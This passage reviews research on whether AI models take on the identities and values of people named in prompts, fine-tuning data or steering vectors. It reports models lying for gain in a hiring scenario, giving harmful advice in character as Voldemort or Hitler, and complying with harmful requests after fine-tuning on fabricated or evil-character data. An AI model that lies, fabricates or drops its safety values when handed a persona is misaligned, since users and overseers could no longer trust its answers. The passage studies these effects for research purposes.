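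The training data explain this. Every game with a description came from a player rated at least 2200, so the model never saw a description paired with weak play. The players' styles did vary, so the model could learn what each description meant. Prompts that spelled out particular bad habits did weaken the model. Telling it to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered its rating from 1794 to 1605.

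Similarly, if every text labelled as expert in a language model's training data came from someone ambitious, asking the model for "an unambitious expert" might have as little effect as asking the chess model to "play badly on purpose" had.

The final version of CHSM8 played about 150 rating points worse when prompted to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, although the humans it learned from won 53.8% of the games in which they made sacrifices. Strong players usually calculate whether a sacrifice will work, and the model copied the sacrifices without that calculation. A disposition that helps an expert can therefore make an imitator perform worse if it lacks the expert's judgement.

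### How an imitator can beat the people it learned from

A perfect imitation of a player can't outplay that player. But a model that predicts people's moves doesn't have to play each move as often as people would. *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and others, showed that a model trained on human games can play better than the people in those games if it favours the moves it predicts are most likely. One of the paper's models learned only from players rated 1500 or below.

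The usual way to do this is to lower the temperature T, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the model gives move m the probability p(m), it plays the move with a probability proportional to

p(m)^(1/T).

At temperature T = 1, the model plays each move with the probability it assigns to that move. As T approaches 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose a model learns equally from three players. In some position, each player finds the best move half the time and otherwise plays one particular wrong move, which is different for each player. The model gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each wrong move 1/6. At temperature T = 1, it plays the best move half the time, like the players. At T = 0.5, it squares the probabilities, giving 1/4 and 1/36, and rescales them to sum to 1, so it plays the best move 75% of the time. Near T = 0, it almost always plays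 the best move. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which favours the best move because their mistakes are spread over different moves.

The vote picks the wrong move when the players usually make the same mistake. If all three play the same bad move 60% of the time and the best move 40%, the model near T = 0 always plays the bad move and does worse than any of them.

Against players rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it chose moves at random according to its predictions, and at 2260 when it always chose the most probable move for a player of that rating. That gain of 124 points still left it 240 points below the players it was meant to imitate. Choosing the most probable move removes random errors, but it can't supply a move that the network gives little probability because the network can't calculate why the move works.

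### Skill, style and values

Chess models can imitate more than moves. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where a human had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the human had played on. Whether a player resigns a lost game or plays on depends on temperament as well as skill.

The rules of chess fix the goal, so a model can predict nearly every move by assuming that the player wants to win. A player's moves show whether they like risk or prefer quiet positions, but seldom whether they are honest, what they would do with power, or what they would refuse to do for money. Bobby Fischer gave up the world title in 1975 because the chess federation wouldn't accept all his conditions for defending it. A model that had learned all his games perfectly could not predict that.

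## Does taking on an identity from a prompt change a model's values?

Researchers can give a language model a person's identity and then ask it about power, lying or money, which they can't do with a chess model. If the language model's answers differ from those it gives by default, it may have taken on some of the person's values along with the identity.

### Toxic remarks in famous voices

One of the first large tests looked only at abusive language. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to speak exactly like one of 90 people or characters. They then prompted it about countries, religions, professions and other subjects, mostly by asking it to say something bad. An automated tool scored the remarks for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from five attempts.

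With no persona, the average was 0.11. It rose to 0.40 for dictators, 0.29 for journalists, 0.18 for politicians in democracies and 0.15 for businesspeople. ChatGPT also responded to more requests for toxic remarks, from 13% by default to 86% when it played a dictator. The difference in averages was much smaller when it only had to finish a sentence someone else had begun, with 0.09 by default and 0.16 for dictators.

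These toxicity scores are weak evidence about values. The prompt told ChatGPT to copy the person's style and choice of words, and a blunt speaker can score high without wishing anyone harm. Deshpande and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's own opinion of a person strongly influenced how toxic its imitation was. The persona "a bad person", which names nobody, scored 0.62, well above the dictators. ChatGPT may therefore have been imitating a generic villain rather than the particular people named.

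### Harmless facts about Hitler

In a later experiment, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, filled the input with questions and answers about Hitler's life, including his birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. They did not name him or ask for anything offensive. Each answer was true and harmless by itself. One gave his birthplace as Austria, near the German border.

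The researchers then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name and its mother's name. Five other questions tested its values by asking what it would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about men and women, what it would wish for, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what philosophical thoughts it had. They asked each question 20 times for each number of facts. Another model rated the answers about values from 0 to 100 for alignment, meaning roughly how well they fitted a safe and well-meaning assistant.

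Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always after 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, which also covered daily life, science, ethics and AI, the score fell from about 91 to 74. Many of those questions gave the persona little to disagree about, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers ask. The write-up also reports an alignment of 20–30% after 32 facts, so the size of the fall is uncertain, although alignment fell in every case.

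GPT-4.1 kept more of its usual values. It claimed the identity up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment fell only to 70–80%. Qwen3 Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B needed more facts than Llama before they took on the identity.

The method also worked with admired figures. When Llama was given 32 facts about Abraham Lincoln, George Washington or Franklin Roosevelt, 40–60% of its answers related to that president. But an answer can fit a president's era without reflecting his views, so these percentages don't show whether a model given facts about Lincoln would judge a question about slavery or executive power as he did.

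A model seems much more likely to take on the identity of a famous person than an obscure one. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same method with 15 historical personas, including unnamed types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Given 32 facts about a persona, Llama 3.3 70B took on the identity in 50% of its answers on average. The rate was 80–100% for the more famous figures and zero for some obscure ones.

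Sturgeon and colleagues also had a model rate how in character Llama's answers to open questions were, from 0 for a generic assistant to 100 for a deeply in-character reply. With 32 facts, the average was 30. They then used a system prompt (a standing instruction for the whole conversation) to describe the person's identity, era, manner and knowledge. Llama now claimed the identity every time, but its answers to the open questions still averaged only 59.

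### Why a few facts can make such a difference

As the facts accumulated, Llama's identity hardly changed at first, then changed quickly, then levelled off. Berczi and colleagues explain this with the mathematics from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

Suppose the model considers only two possibilities, that the speaker is a particular person, z, or that it is anyone else, z′. With c as the input, taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives a sum of the starting odds and the evidence from the facts:

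log [p(z | c) / p(z′ | c)] = log [p(z) / p(z′)] + log [p(c | z) / p(c | z′)].

The first term on the right is strongly negative, because an assistant is very unlikely to be Hitler. Each fact that fits him better than it fits other people increases the second term. If L is the total, the probability of z is

p(z | c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

In a simplified example, L starts at −6 and each fact adds 1, so that after k facts L = k − 6.

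| Facts in the input | Log-odds, L | Probability of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% |
| 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

The first three facts raise the probability by less than five percentage points, and the next six raise it by about 90. Someone who tested the model with three facts would probably conclude that they had no effect.

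Real facts don't all add the same amount of evidence. In *Belief Dynamics*, the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the tenth example adds less than the second. With that adjustment, the formula's predicted probabilities for a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones in cases not used to fit it. The paper's examples expressed the values directly, for instance by agreeing with a ruthless statement. The facts about Hitler contained no opinions, so any change in values had to come from what the model associated with him.

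Berczi and colleagues argue that the model favors a single explanation for all the facts, such as one well-known person's life, over treating each answer as a separate oddity and otherwise remaining an assistant. This would explain why the method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and archaic bird names, even with 90 examples. Fine-tuning on bird names can change a model's outlook, but bird names given as examples in the input don't identify a particular person.

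The formula describes only how likely the model is to adopt an identity, not how it behaves afterward. Llama and GPT-4.1 both usually claimed to be Hitler, but Llama's alignment fell much further. GPT-4.1's assistant training may limit what it will express in any role, though the experiment didn't test this.

### The objection that it is only role play

A reader who tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment often got answers about Hitler instead of answers in his voice. Llama wrote in one answer that the user seemed to be assembling a profile, and in another that "the individual in question" probably held traditional views on gender roles. The reader suspected that the model had recognised that the user wanted it to play a part and was following that unstated instruction. If so, the low alignment scores would reflect obedience and be weak evidence about the model's own values.

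Berczi and colleagues largely agreed, replying that they had seen the same behaviour and that inducing a persona through examples is "largely role-play". But they still count it as a form of persona selection, because the model then shows the character's typical behaviour. They think fine-tuning may differ from using examples in whether the model is aware of playing a part. In their early results with examples in the input, the model showed this awareness in some answers but not others.

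The reader's version of the experiment may have made such awareness more likely because it put all the facts into one user message, where they look more like a profile of somebody else than they would as the model's own earlier answers.

Even if the objection is right, the experiment shows that harmless-looking text can change the opinions a model gives users. The objection matters more for predicting what happens later, because a model that is knowingly playing Hitler should be easier to bring back to its usual values than one that no longer distinguishes the role from itself.

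Measurements inside the model suggest that it is role-playing, at least for factual beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues compared two groups of statements now known to be false. Darwin would have accepted the first group, which included the claim that light travels through a substance called the aether, but rejected the second, which included the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a prompt made the model share his outlook, a probe that separates true statements from false ones should start to classify the first group as true.

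On average over the 15 personas, a system prompt lowered the probe's score by 1.88 for falsehoods the person would have rejected and by 0.91 for falsehoods the person would have believed. The persona's false beliefs therefore lost less than other falsehoods, but the probe still didn't score them as true. Scores for modern truths that the person's era rejected didn't clearly fall more than scores for other truths.

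Much of this protection depended little on which person the facts described. The gap between the two groups of falsehoods grew by 0.88 with 32 facts about the right figure, and still grew by 0.67 with 32 facts about the other figures. Llama may have been responding mostly to signs that the speaker came from the past, although a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed the protection only with facts about the right figure.

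Values are harder to check with a probe than factual beliefs are. A probe trained on facts can test whether a model playing Darwin represents the aether as real, but it can't determine whether a model playing Stalin wants power.

### Measuring identity and values separately

In *Personascope* (June 2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues separately scored how fully a model takes on an identity and how far its values move. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B the identities of Stalin, Marie Curie, Lord Voldemort and Darth Vader. Each model received either a short system prompt or a set of 4 or 32 biographical examples. GPT-4.1 judged the answers to a panel of 30 test items.

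The depth score combines five measures of identity: whether the model introduces itself as the persona, denies being an AI, denies playing a role, stays in character when told to step out of it, and gives the persona priority over the assistant.

The value drift score combines six measures. Two track how much the model stops refusing harmful requests and how much it engages with them in character. A third tracks whether it gives in during a longer conversation. Two more count harmful or callous answers to sets of questions about values. The last checks whether the model claims knowledge its persona couldn't have, such as when Voldemort insists that he knows the programming language Python. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

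Most combinations of model, persona and method produced a deep identity with little value drift. GPT-4.1's results as Voldemort depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

| Input | Depth of identity | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Name, with an instruction to speak in his voice and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
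| Instruction to adopt his persona and answer as he would | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The bare name produced most of the identity but less than a third of the drift that the original, fuller instruction did. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the instruction to answer in character makes the model act on the persona's values. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a person's name without the model adopting that person's values, but the comparison covers only one fictional villain on one model. It also doesn't show whether a bare name gives the model any of the person's ability.

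The same split appeared in individual answers. Given biographical examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort but declined to answer when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. With the fuller system prompt, it stayed in character and advised turning the public against the journalists.

GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern when given Stalin's identity. On every measure, the identity was at least as deep with a system prompt as with fine-tuning, while 32 examples produced almost no value drift. Curie's identity was also deep, with drift close to zero.

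These small effects from examples seem to conflict with the Hitler experiment. This is probably partly because the drift score includes refusals of openly harmful requests, whereas the Hitler experiment tested only the model's opinions. A persona may change what a model says about ruling the world before it changes whether the model will help someone make a dangerous gas. GPT-4.1 was also the more resistant model in the earlier experiment.

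None of the combinations produced large value drift without a deep identity. But every combination was an attempt to create an identity, so this result doesn't show that values can change only through one. When such an attempt fails, the model usually remains the ordinary assistant, with its ordinary values. Prompting for cruelty without naming anyone might well have produced drift without an identity.

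Claude Haiku 4.5 took on identities from prompts much less than the other models did. With a system prompt, its depth score was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Claude usually answered the questions about identity, but as an assistant, so refusals don't explain the difference. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training of Claude's character suppresses other personas. They tested only one small Claude model, so larger or newer versions may behave differently.

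The length of a conversation may also affect how far values move. GPT-4.1, playing Voldemort, refused a request about dangerous chemicals on the third turn but gave advice on suppressing the press on the ninth. The change might be due to the different subject rather than the longer conversation. By contrast, *Stick to your Role!* (2024) found that fictional characters played by an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, moved back towards the model's neutral values as conversations lengthened. The exchanges between Voldemort's two answers were all in character, which may have reinforced the role.

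The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. In one case, replacing a leading question with an open one lowered Voldemort's score for defending his claims from 0.94 to 0.55. The published scores use the open wording. Most combinations had only eight samples per question, although increasing this to 32 for GPT-4.1's Voldemort changed little. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same answers, the system prompt's drift score fell only from 0.64 to 0.58.

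### What Curie's low score leaves out

The value drift score measures only movement towards harm. It wouldn't rise if the Curie prompt made a model more persistent, less interested in money and more willing to give discoveries away, as Curie was. Her near-zero result therefore shows that her persona didn't make the model harmful, but the model could still have adopted her values or ambitions.

A high score is ambiguous too. GPT-4.1's answers as Voldemort were more harmful than usual, but a generic villain might have given the same ones. The problem is more serious for Stalin, who held particular views on property, class and the party that other dictators rejected, because a model could become ruthless under his name without adopting any of those views.

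Researchers could address this by comparing people who would disagree. They might give one model Stalin's identity and another the identity of a dictator who protected private property, then ask both how to run a failing factory. They could also compare Curie with Thomas Edison, who patented many inventions, by asking both personas whether a programmer should give away useful software. That question mentions neither science nor radium, so a consistent difference between the answers would be better evidence that the models had adopted each person's attitudes.

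### When any prompt would do

A change in behaviour may also have nothing to do with the identity in the prompt. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (2026) shows how easily researchers could mistake such a change for an effect of the identity. Researchers told seven models that they were other AI systems, for example "You are Claude". In 29 of 38 pairings, the model accepted the identity at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 readily agreed that it was Kimi, a Chinese model, so Claude's resistance to villains may not extend to every identity.

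In one test, the models could gain by lying. In one scenario, a hiring manager asked whether the model had finished summarising a document and promised to hire only candidates who said yes. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 lied in about two thirds of cases with no system prompt, and in 22% when told it was Claude.

Claude's name had no clear advantage over other assistant identities. Those identities, including GLM's own name and an unnamed "helpful assistant", reduced the rate to between 20% and 40%, and a system prompt containing only the date reduced it to 43%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model any sign of ordinary use, rather than from the model adopting Claude's honesty along with its name.

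The identity had a larger effect on politically sensitive questions about China. GLM answered 17% of them without censorship by default and 85% when told it was Claude. Even here, Claude's character may not have been the cause, because GLM seems to have adjusted to where it supposedly came from. It answered 62–81% without censorship when told that a Western company had developed it, and 27% when told that its developer was in Beijing.

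The direction of the change also depended on the model. Giving Llama 3.3 70B Claude's name made it lie more often, in 87% of cases instead of 74%, possibly because Llama treated the identity as a cue to play along with the test.

### From stated values to choices

Researchers can also put a value in the prompt without naming a person. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used a standard psychological theory that divides human values into ten kinds, including power, tradition and benevolence. One prompt told the model to imagine being someone who "greatly values power", followed by a short description of status and control. They then tested whether this changed the model's answers about behaviour the way the same value does among people.

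They worked out how strongly each value went with each behaviour across many differently prompted runs. This gave a table of correlations for the model, C^M, which they compared with a table from studies of people, C^H:

S = ρ(vec(C^H), vec(C^M)).

Here vec turns a table into one long list, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows the average for seven models.

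| Test | What it covers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Trading one's own gain against a charity's | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often someone does things that express a value | 0.73 |
| Big Five | Personality traits | 0.64 |
| Donation causes | Which causes someone would support | 0.45 |
| Prosocialness | Helping and sharing | 0.39 |

Prompted values clearly affected answers on subjects that the prompts didn't mention. For example, the description of power doesn't mention charity. The models did worst on helping and sharing, where one small model, Llama 3 8B, showed no agreement with people.

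The measure compares the pattern of correlations and ignores their strength. Suppose that among people, giving correlates at −0.2 with valuing power and at +0.2 with valuing benevolence. A model with correlations of −0.8 and +0.8 would score a perfect 1 on those two values, despite exaggerating both links fourfold. Since models often exaggerate the ties between personality traits, a persona that values power could be much more selfish than a real person who does.

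Most of this "behaviour" also consists of answers to questionnaires. The questions in the everyday test are about actions a language model can't perform, and the charity game involves money it doesn't have. The value prompt was still in the input during every test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the value would last without it. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states. A model that had learned from text how power-seeking people behave could produce the same results by imitating them.

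In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of the value with a completed questionnaire from which the model could infer it. Average agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, while Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

A real person's name is more like the questionnaire than like the description, because the model has to infer what the person valued. Some models may therefore take on a person's values much less reliably from a name than from a sentence stating them. A user writing that sentence could also leave out any values they didn't want.

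## What changes when an identity is trained in or steered from inside?

A name in a prompt affects a model only while the prompt is in context, but a character produced by fine-tuning can appear in later conversations that never mention the person. Activation steering could, in principle, add or remove a single trait.

### One character or many habits

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 200 answers about economics that all favour free markets. The model could learn a separate habit for each question, or it could learn to write as someone with right-wing views, which would account for all the answers at once. Weak evidence for such an author adds up, as it does with biographical facts in a prompt. If a right-wing author is only 5% more likely than another author to give each answer, 200 answers multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

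This is only an analogy, because fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't calculate these odds. An author who is right-wing only about economics would fit the data equally well. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites earlier work on harmful training data, which found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow one.

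Fine-tuning on a real person's biography has also led models to adopt that person's persona. However, Berczi and colleagues found that a system prompt gave GPT-4.1 a Stalin identity at least as deep as fine-tuning did.

### Training on a character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the character behind the training text matters more than the errors in it. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, a flattering or a fabricating assistant, with 6,000 answers for each character in each subject. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on these answers and, for comparison, trained other copies on wrong advice that expressed no particular character.

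The misalignment test counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or plainly unethical acts. Models trained on wrong advice scored close to zero, while those trained on the evil assistant's answers scored much higher. All three characters carried over to subjects outside the training data, though malice did so less strongly than flattery and fabrication. Training on the evil character barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, whereas training on wrong advice lowered them.

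The comparison is somewhat biased toward the character explanation, because the two sets of answers differed in harmfulness as well as character. An assistant instructed to be malicious writes more harmful text than one that gives bad advice.

Graham and colleagues used much milder data. They had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and tested the resulting models on other subjects, from criminal justice and the environment to holidays and food. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment with data that a company might use. Positive numbers in the table are average shifts to the left on subjects outside the training data.

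| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice that blames systemic causes | 50 | +0.152 |

Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly shifted. Some answers were extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model produced the argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Graham and colleagues report that one fine-tuned model gave extreme answers to a harmless-looking prompt 28% of the time.

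The effect varied between models and measures, and was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, where the shifts were +0.09 and −0.04. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward shift.

Part of the change may be a shallow association between words. The right-leaning models also became more likely to choose right over left, and starboard over port, when asked about physical directions. But some results look like the model adopting a particular character. A model trained on a snobbish professor's answers about classical music became more right-wing on some topics and more left-wing on the environment. The right-leaning economics model accepted claims about race and intelligence when they were phrased in academic language, but resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

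Prompting the model with five of the training examples reproduced most of the shift from fine-tuning on new economics questions, but much less of it on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning answers. Fine-tuning used all 200 examples, so the number of examples may explain some of this gap. A prompt that directly described the economist changed the model's tone a great deal but changed its ideology less coherently.

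Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model except one trained on false food-safety advice, which lost 16.2 points. Training in these experiments changed the models' values but otherwise left their general ability about the same. Neither group tested whether the character made a model better at anything, such as whether the economist's answers made it better at economics.

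### The writer and the person being imitated

A model fine-tuned on another model's imitation of Curie could take on Curie's character, or that of the model that wrote the answers.

Researchers separated these two influences by having AI models imitate one another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 1,000 requests, first normally and then imitating each of the other two. The imitators received either the other model's name or three unlabelled samples of its answers. The researchers removed any explicit mention of identity, fine-tuned three student models on the answers, and asked the students who they were.

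The imitations were partly successful. A classifier that could tell the three writers apart 82% of the time rated the answers as 13.7 percentage points more like the imitated model than the writer's normal answers. The students picked up most of this style, and their own writing on new subjects moved 10.6 points towards the imitated model. But they claimed to be that model only 0.3 points more often. After training on Gemini's imitation of GPT, for example, a student typically wrote more like GPT without becoming more likely to say it was GPT.

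The students claimed to be the actual writer 17.7 points more often than after training on human answers. That figure is harder to interpret because training on human answers also made them less likely to give their original identity. In an exception to the general pattern, DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from Gemini's imitation of Claude, and its claims shifted clearly from Gemini towards Claude.

A model trained on synthetic text in Curie's voice might therefore learn her phrasing but the outlook of the assistant that wrote the text. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment measured which name a student gave, and a model can give one name while making choices typical of another. The students had also probably seen many answers labelled as GPT's or Claude's during pretraining, which could help them recognise the writer.

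The extrapolation to human ghostwriters is even weaker. A politician's speeches may carry a speechwriter's habits, but if the model's training data never names the speechwriter, the model has no identity to attach those habits to and may treat them as the politician's. A ghostwriter also usually tries to express the client's opinions, so the speeches could be a good guide to the politician's public positions but not to how the politician reasons.

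A direct test would be to have Claude and GPT each write answers as Curie, then train one student model on each set and give both students choices on which Claude and GPT normally disagree. If the students disagreed in the same way, they would have inherited something from the models that wrote their training answers, even though both models wrote as Curie.

### Building a direction for a trait

Activation steering doesn't involve training on a person's text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated a way to find activation directions for character traits and called these directions persona vectors. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) sets out the steps.

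The researchers first have a model answer a list of questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction not to. They record the model's activations at one layer and average them over the tokens of each answer. Then they subtract the average for the answers without the trait from the average for those with it, much as Tran and colleagues did for writing style. The difference is the trait's direction, v.

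A small example shows why the subtraction isolates the trait. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. One question gives (3, 5) with the trait and (3, 2) without it, and another gives (5, 7) and (5, 4). The averages are (4, 6) with the trait and (4, 3) without it, so v is (0, 3). The first number cancels out because it depends only on the question.

Adding a positive multiple of v while the model writes strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. Larger multiples are more likely to make the text incoherent.

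Zeng and colleagues tried steering 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added little. They called it steerable if the model scored lower and steering raised the score by at least 10 points. Qwen had 28 steerable traits and gpt-oss had 18. Hyperbole, fabrication and flattery were among the easiest to increase. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being goal-oriented, resourceful and autonomous, were natural in both models. An assistant may therefore pursue a user's task persistently without any persona, though that is different from wanting power or fame for itself.

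Steering is also less reliable for single answers than its average effect suggests. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering directions built from seven kinds of prompt. Each kind worked on average, but often pushed individual answers the opposite way. Steering worked best when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, so a broad quality such as "greatness", which different people show in different ways, should be harder to steer than flattery.

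### The Assistant Axis

A direction can also represent a whole role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for their 275 roles and subtracted that average from the default Assistant's average. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

Steering a model away from the Assistant persona made it take on roles more fully. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. The questions were about identity, so the answers don't show whether the steered model knew more economics.

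The axis measures how far a model is from its default, which is only a rough guide to its values. Models were more likely to answer harmful questions when playing roles further from the Assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, and models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Lu and colleagues used the axis to hold models near their default. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only if its position along the axis falls below a minimum τ:

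h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is above 5, it leaves h unchanged.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with prompts that assigned a persona likely to help with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and minimum that did best on these same measures, so the method may do slightly worse elsewhere.

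Capping would probably weaken a harmless persona too. A user who wanted Curie's willingness to give discoveries away might get more of the Assistant's usual caution instead. The four tests measured general ability, so they can't show whether a capped model would keep any skill that a persona brought out.

### Directions for real people

Researchers have mostly built steering directions for traits and roles. Bas and Novak tried to steer a model towards public figures such as Curie and Turing, but this worked far less well than prompting. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a direction built for a named person gives the model that person's ability or values.

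The closest work builds a steering direction from one person's writing. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took a user's texts and had GPT-3.5 write neutral versions for the same prompts. They subtracted the average activation for the neutral versions from the average for the user's texts, and used the difference to steer Llama 2 7B. Compared with the same model without personalisation, the method improved similarity to what the user wrote by about 8% on average. The gain ranged from under 1% for abstracts of papers to 25.8% for their titles. The tests measured overlap in wording, which is weak evidence about the user's values and no evidence about their skill. A later method, *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026), computes a separate style direction for each cluster of examples instead of using a single average.

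Naming a politician in a prompt affects the ideology that a model represents internally. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians, identified by name. They could predict from the models' activations how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was, even for politicians they hadn't used to fit the predictor. The same predictor also worked for the slant of news outlets. Changing the activations it relied on made the models' essays more liberal or conservative.

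This is good evidence that a name evokes a person's general politics. But the scale measures nothing else about the person. Two senators with the same voting score may differ in honesty, ambition and competence, and steering along this direction couldn't turn a model from one into the other.

### Removing one trait

Someone who wants an expert's skill without the expert's ambition could try subtracting a direction for ambition. Researchers don't seem to have tested this, but they have tried removing other traits.

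*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that Chen and Andy Arditi had recommended because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. The method adds a trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, so that producing the trait requires less change to the weights. Removing the direction afterwards should leave a model with less of the trait. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data full of fabricated answers and used this method to limit the fabrication. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering they tried.

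| Model | Fabrication score with steering | Harmful requests obeyed, no steering | Harmful requests obeyed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. Steering reduced fabrication only partly, but it sharply reduced obedience to harmful requests, even though nobody had targeted that. This may partly have undone damage from the fine-tuning, because the fabricated data seemed to have made the models less likely to refuse.

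Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent side effects. It raised Llama's obedience on this test from 8.2% to 11.9%. The larger Qwen model's obedience stayed the same on this test, fell on a second and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. MMLU alone would not have revealed any of these changes.

There is less evidence on how ability changes when a direction is subtracted while a finished model runs. Tang and colleagues found that this reduced both traits to below 6% and usually kept the text coherent, though Llama's coherence fell to 40% in one case. They didn't measure MMLU for this method. *PERSONA* reports unchanged MMLU scores, but its method adjusts the steering to each question and applied almost none on MMLU, so the test barely measured the effect of a changed personality.

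MMLU may also be the wrong test for ambition. Ambition might help someone persist with a hard problem for months, which short multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal. A better test would subtract ambition from a model during long research tasks and measure both the quality of the work and whether the model sought resources it didn't need.

A trait may also remain after someone removes its direction. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republican from Democratic text. With this direction removed, the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative criticism of the policy, and opposed repealing Obamacare in terms typical of the left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may restore it. Strengthening the direction made the model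 invent quotations and attribute them to real politicians and commentators.

Combining directions to assemble a person trait by trait can weaken some of the traits. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Some pairs of steerable traits weakened each other, but never when one of the two was already natural for the model.

The persona can also change how traits relate to one another. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) compared where 9,493 common words fell along a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction in Llama 3.1 8B. With no persona, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). When the model answered as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal end also tended to be nearer the good end (0.75). When it answered as a conservative Republican, words nearer the conservative end tended to be nearer the good end, and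 the correlation was about as strong.

The researchers trained probes for truth and morality on a model without a persona, and the probes gave politically slanted readings once the model adopted one. Personas could affect steering in the same way. A direction for ambition taken from the ordinary Assistant might be close to "selfish" there but closer to "great" in a model playing Napoleon, so subtracting it could remove different things from the two.

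## How closely does the imitation match the real person?

A model learns about Curie only from the public record, so a user who names her to get her judgement could instead get the judgement of a selfless textbook heroine.

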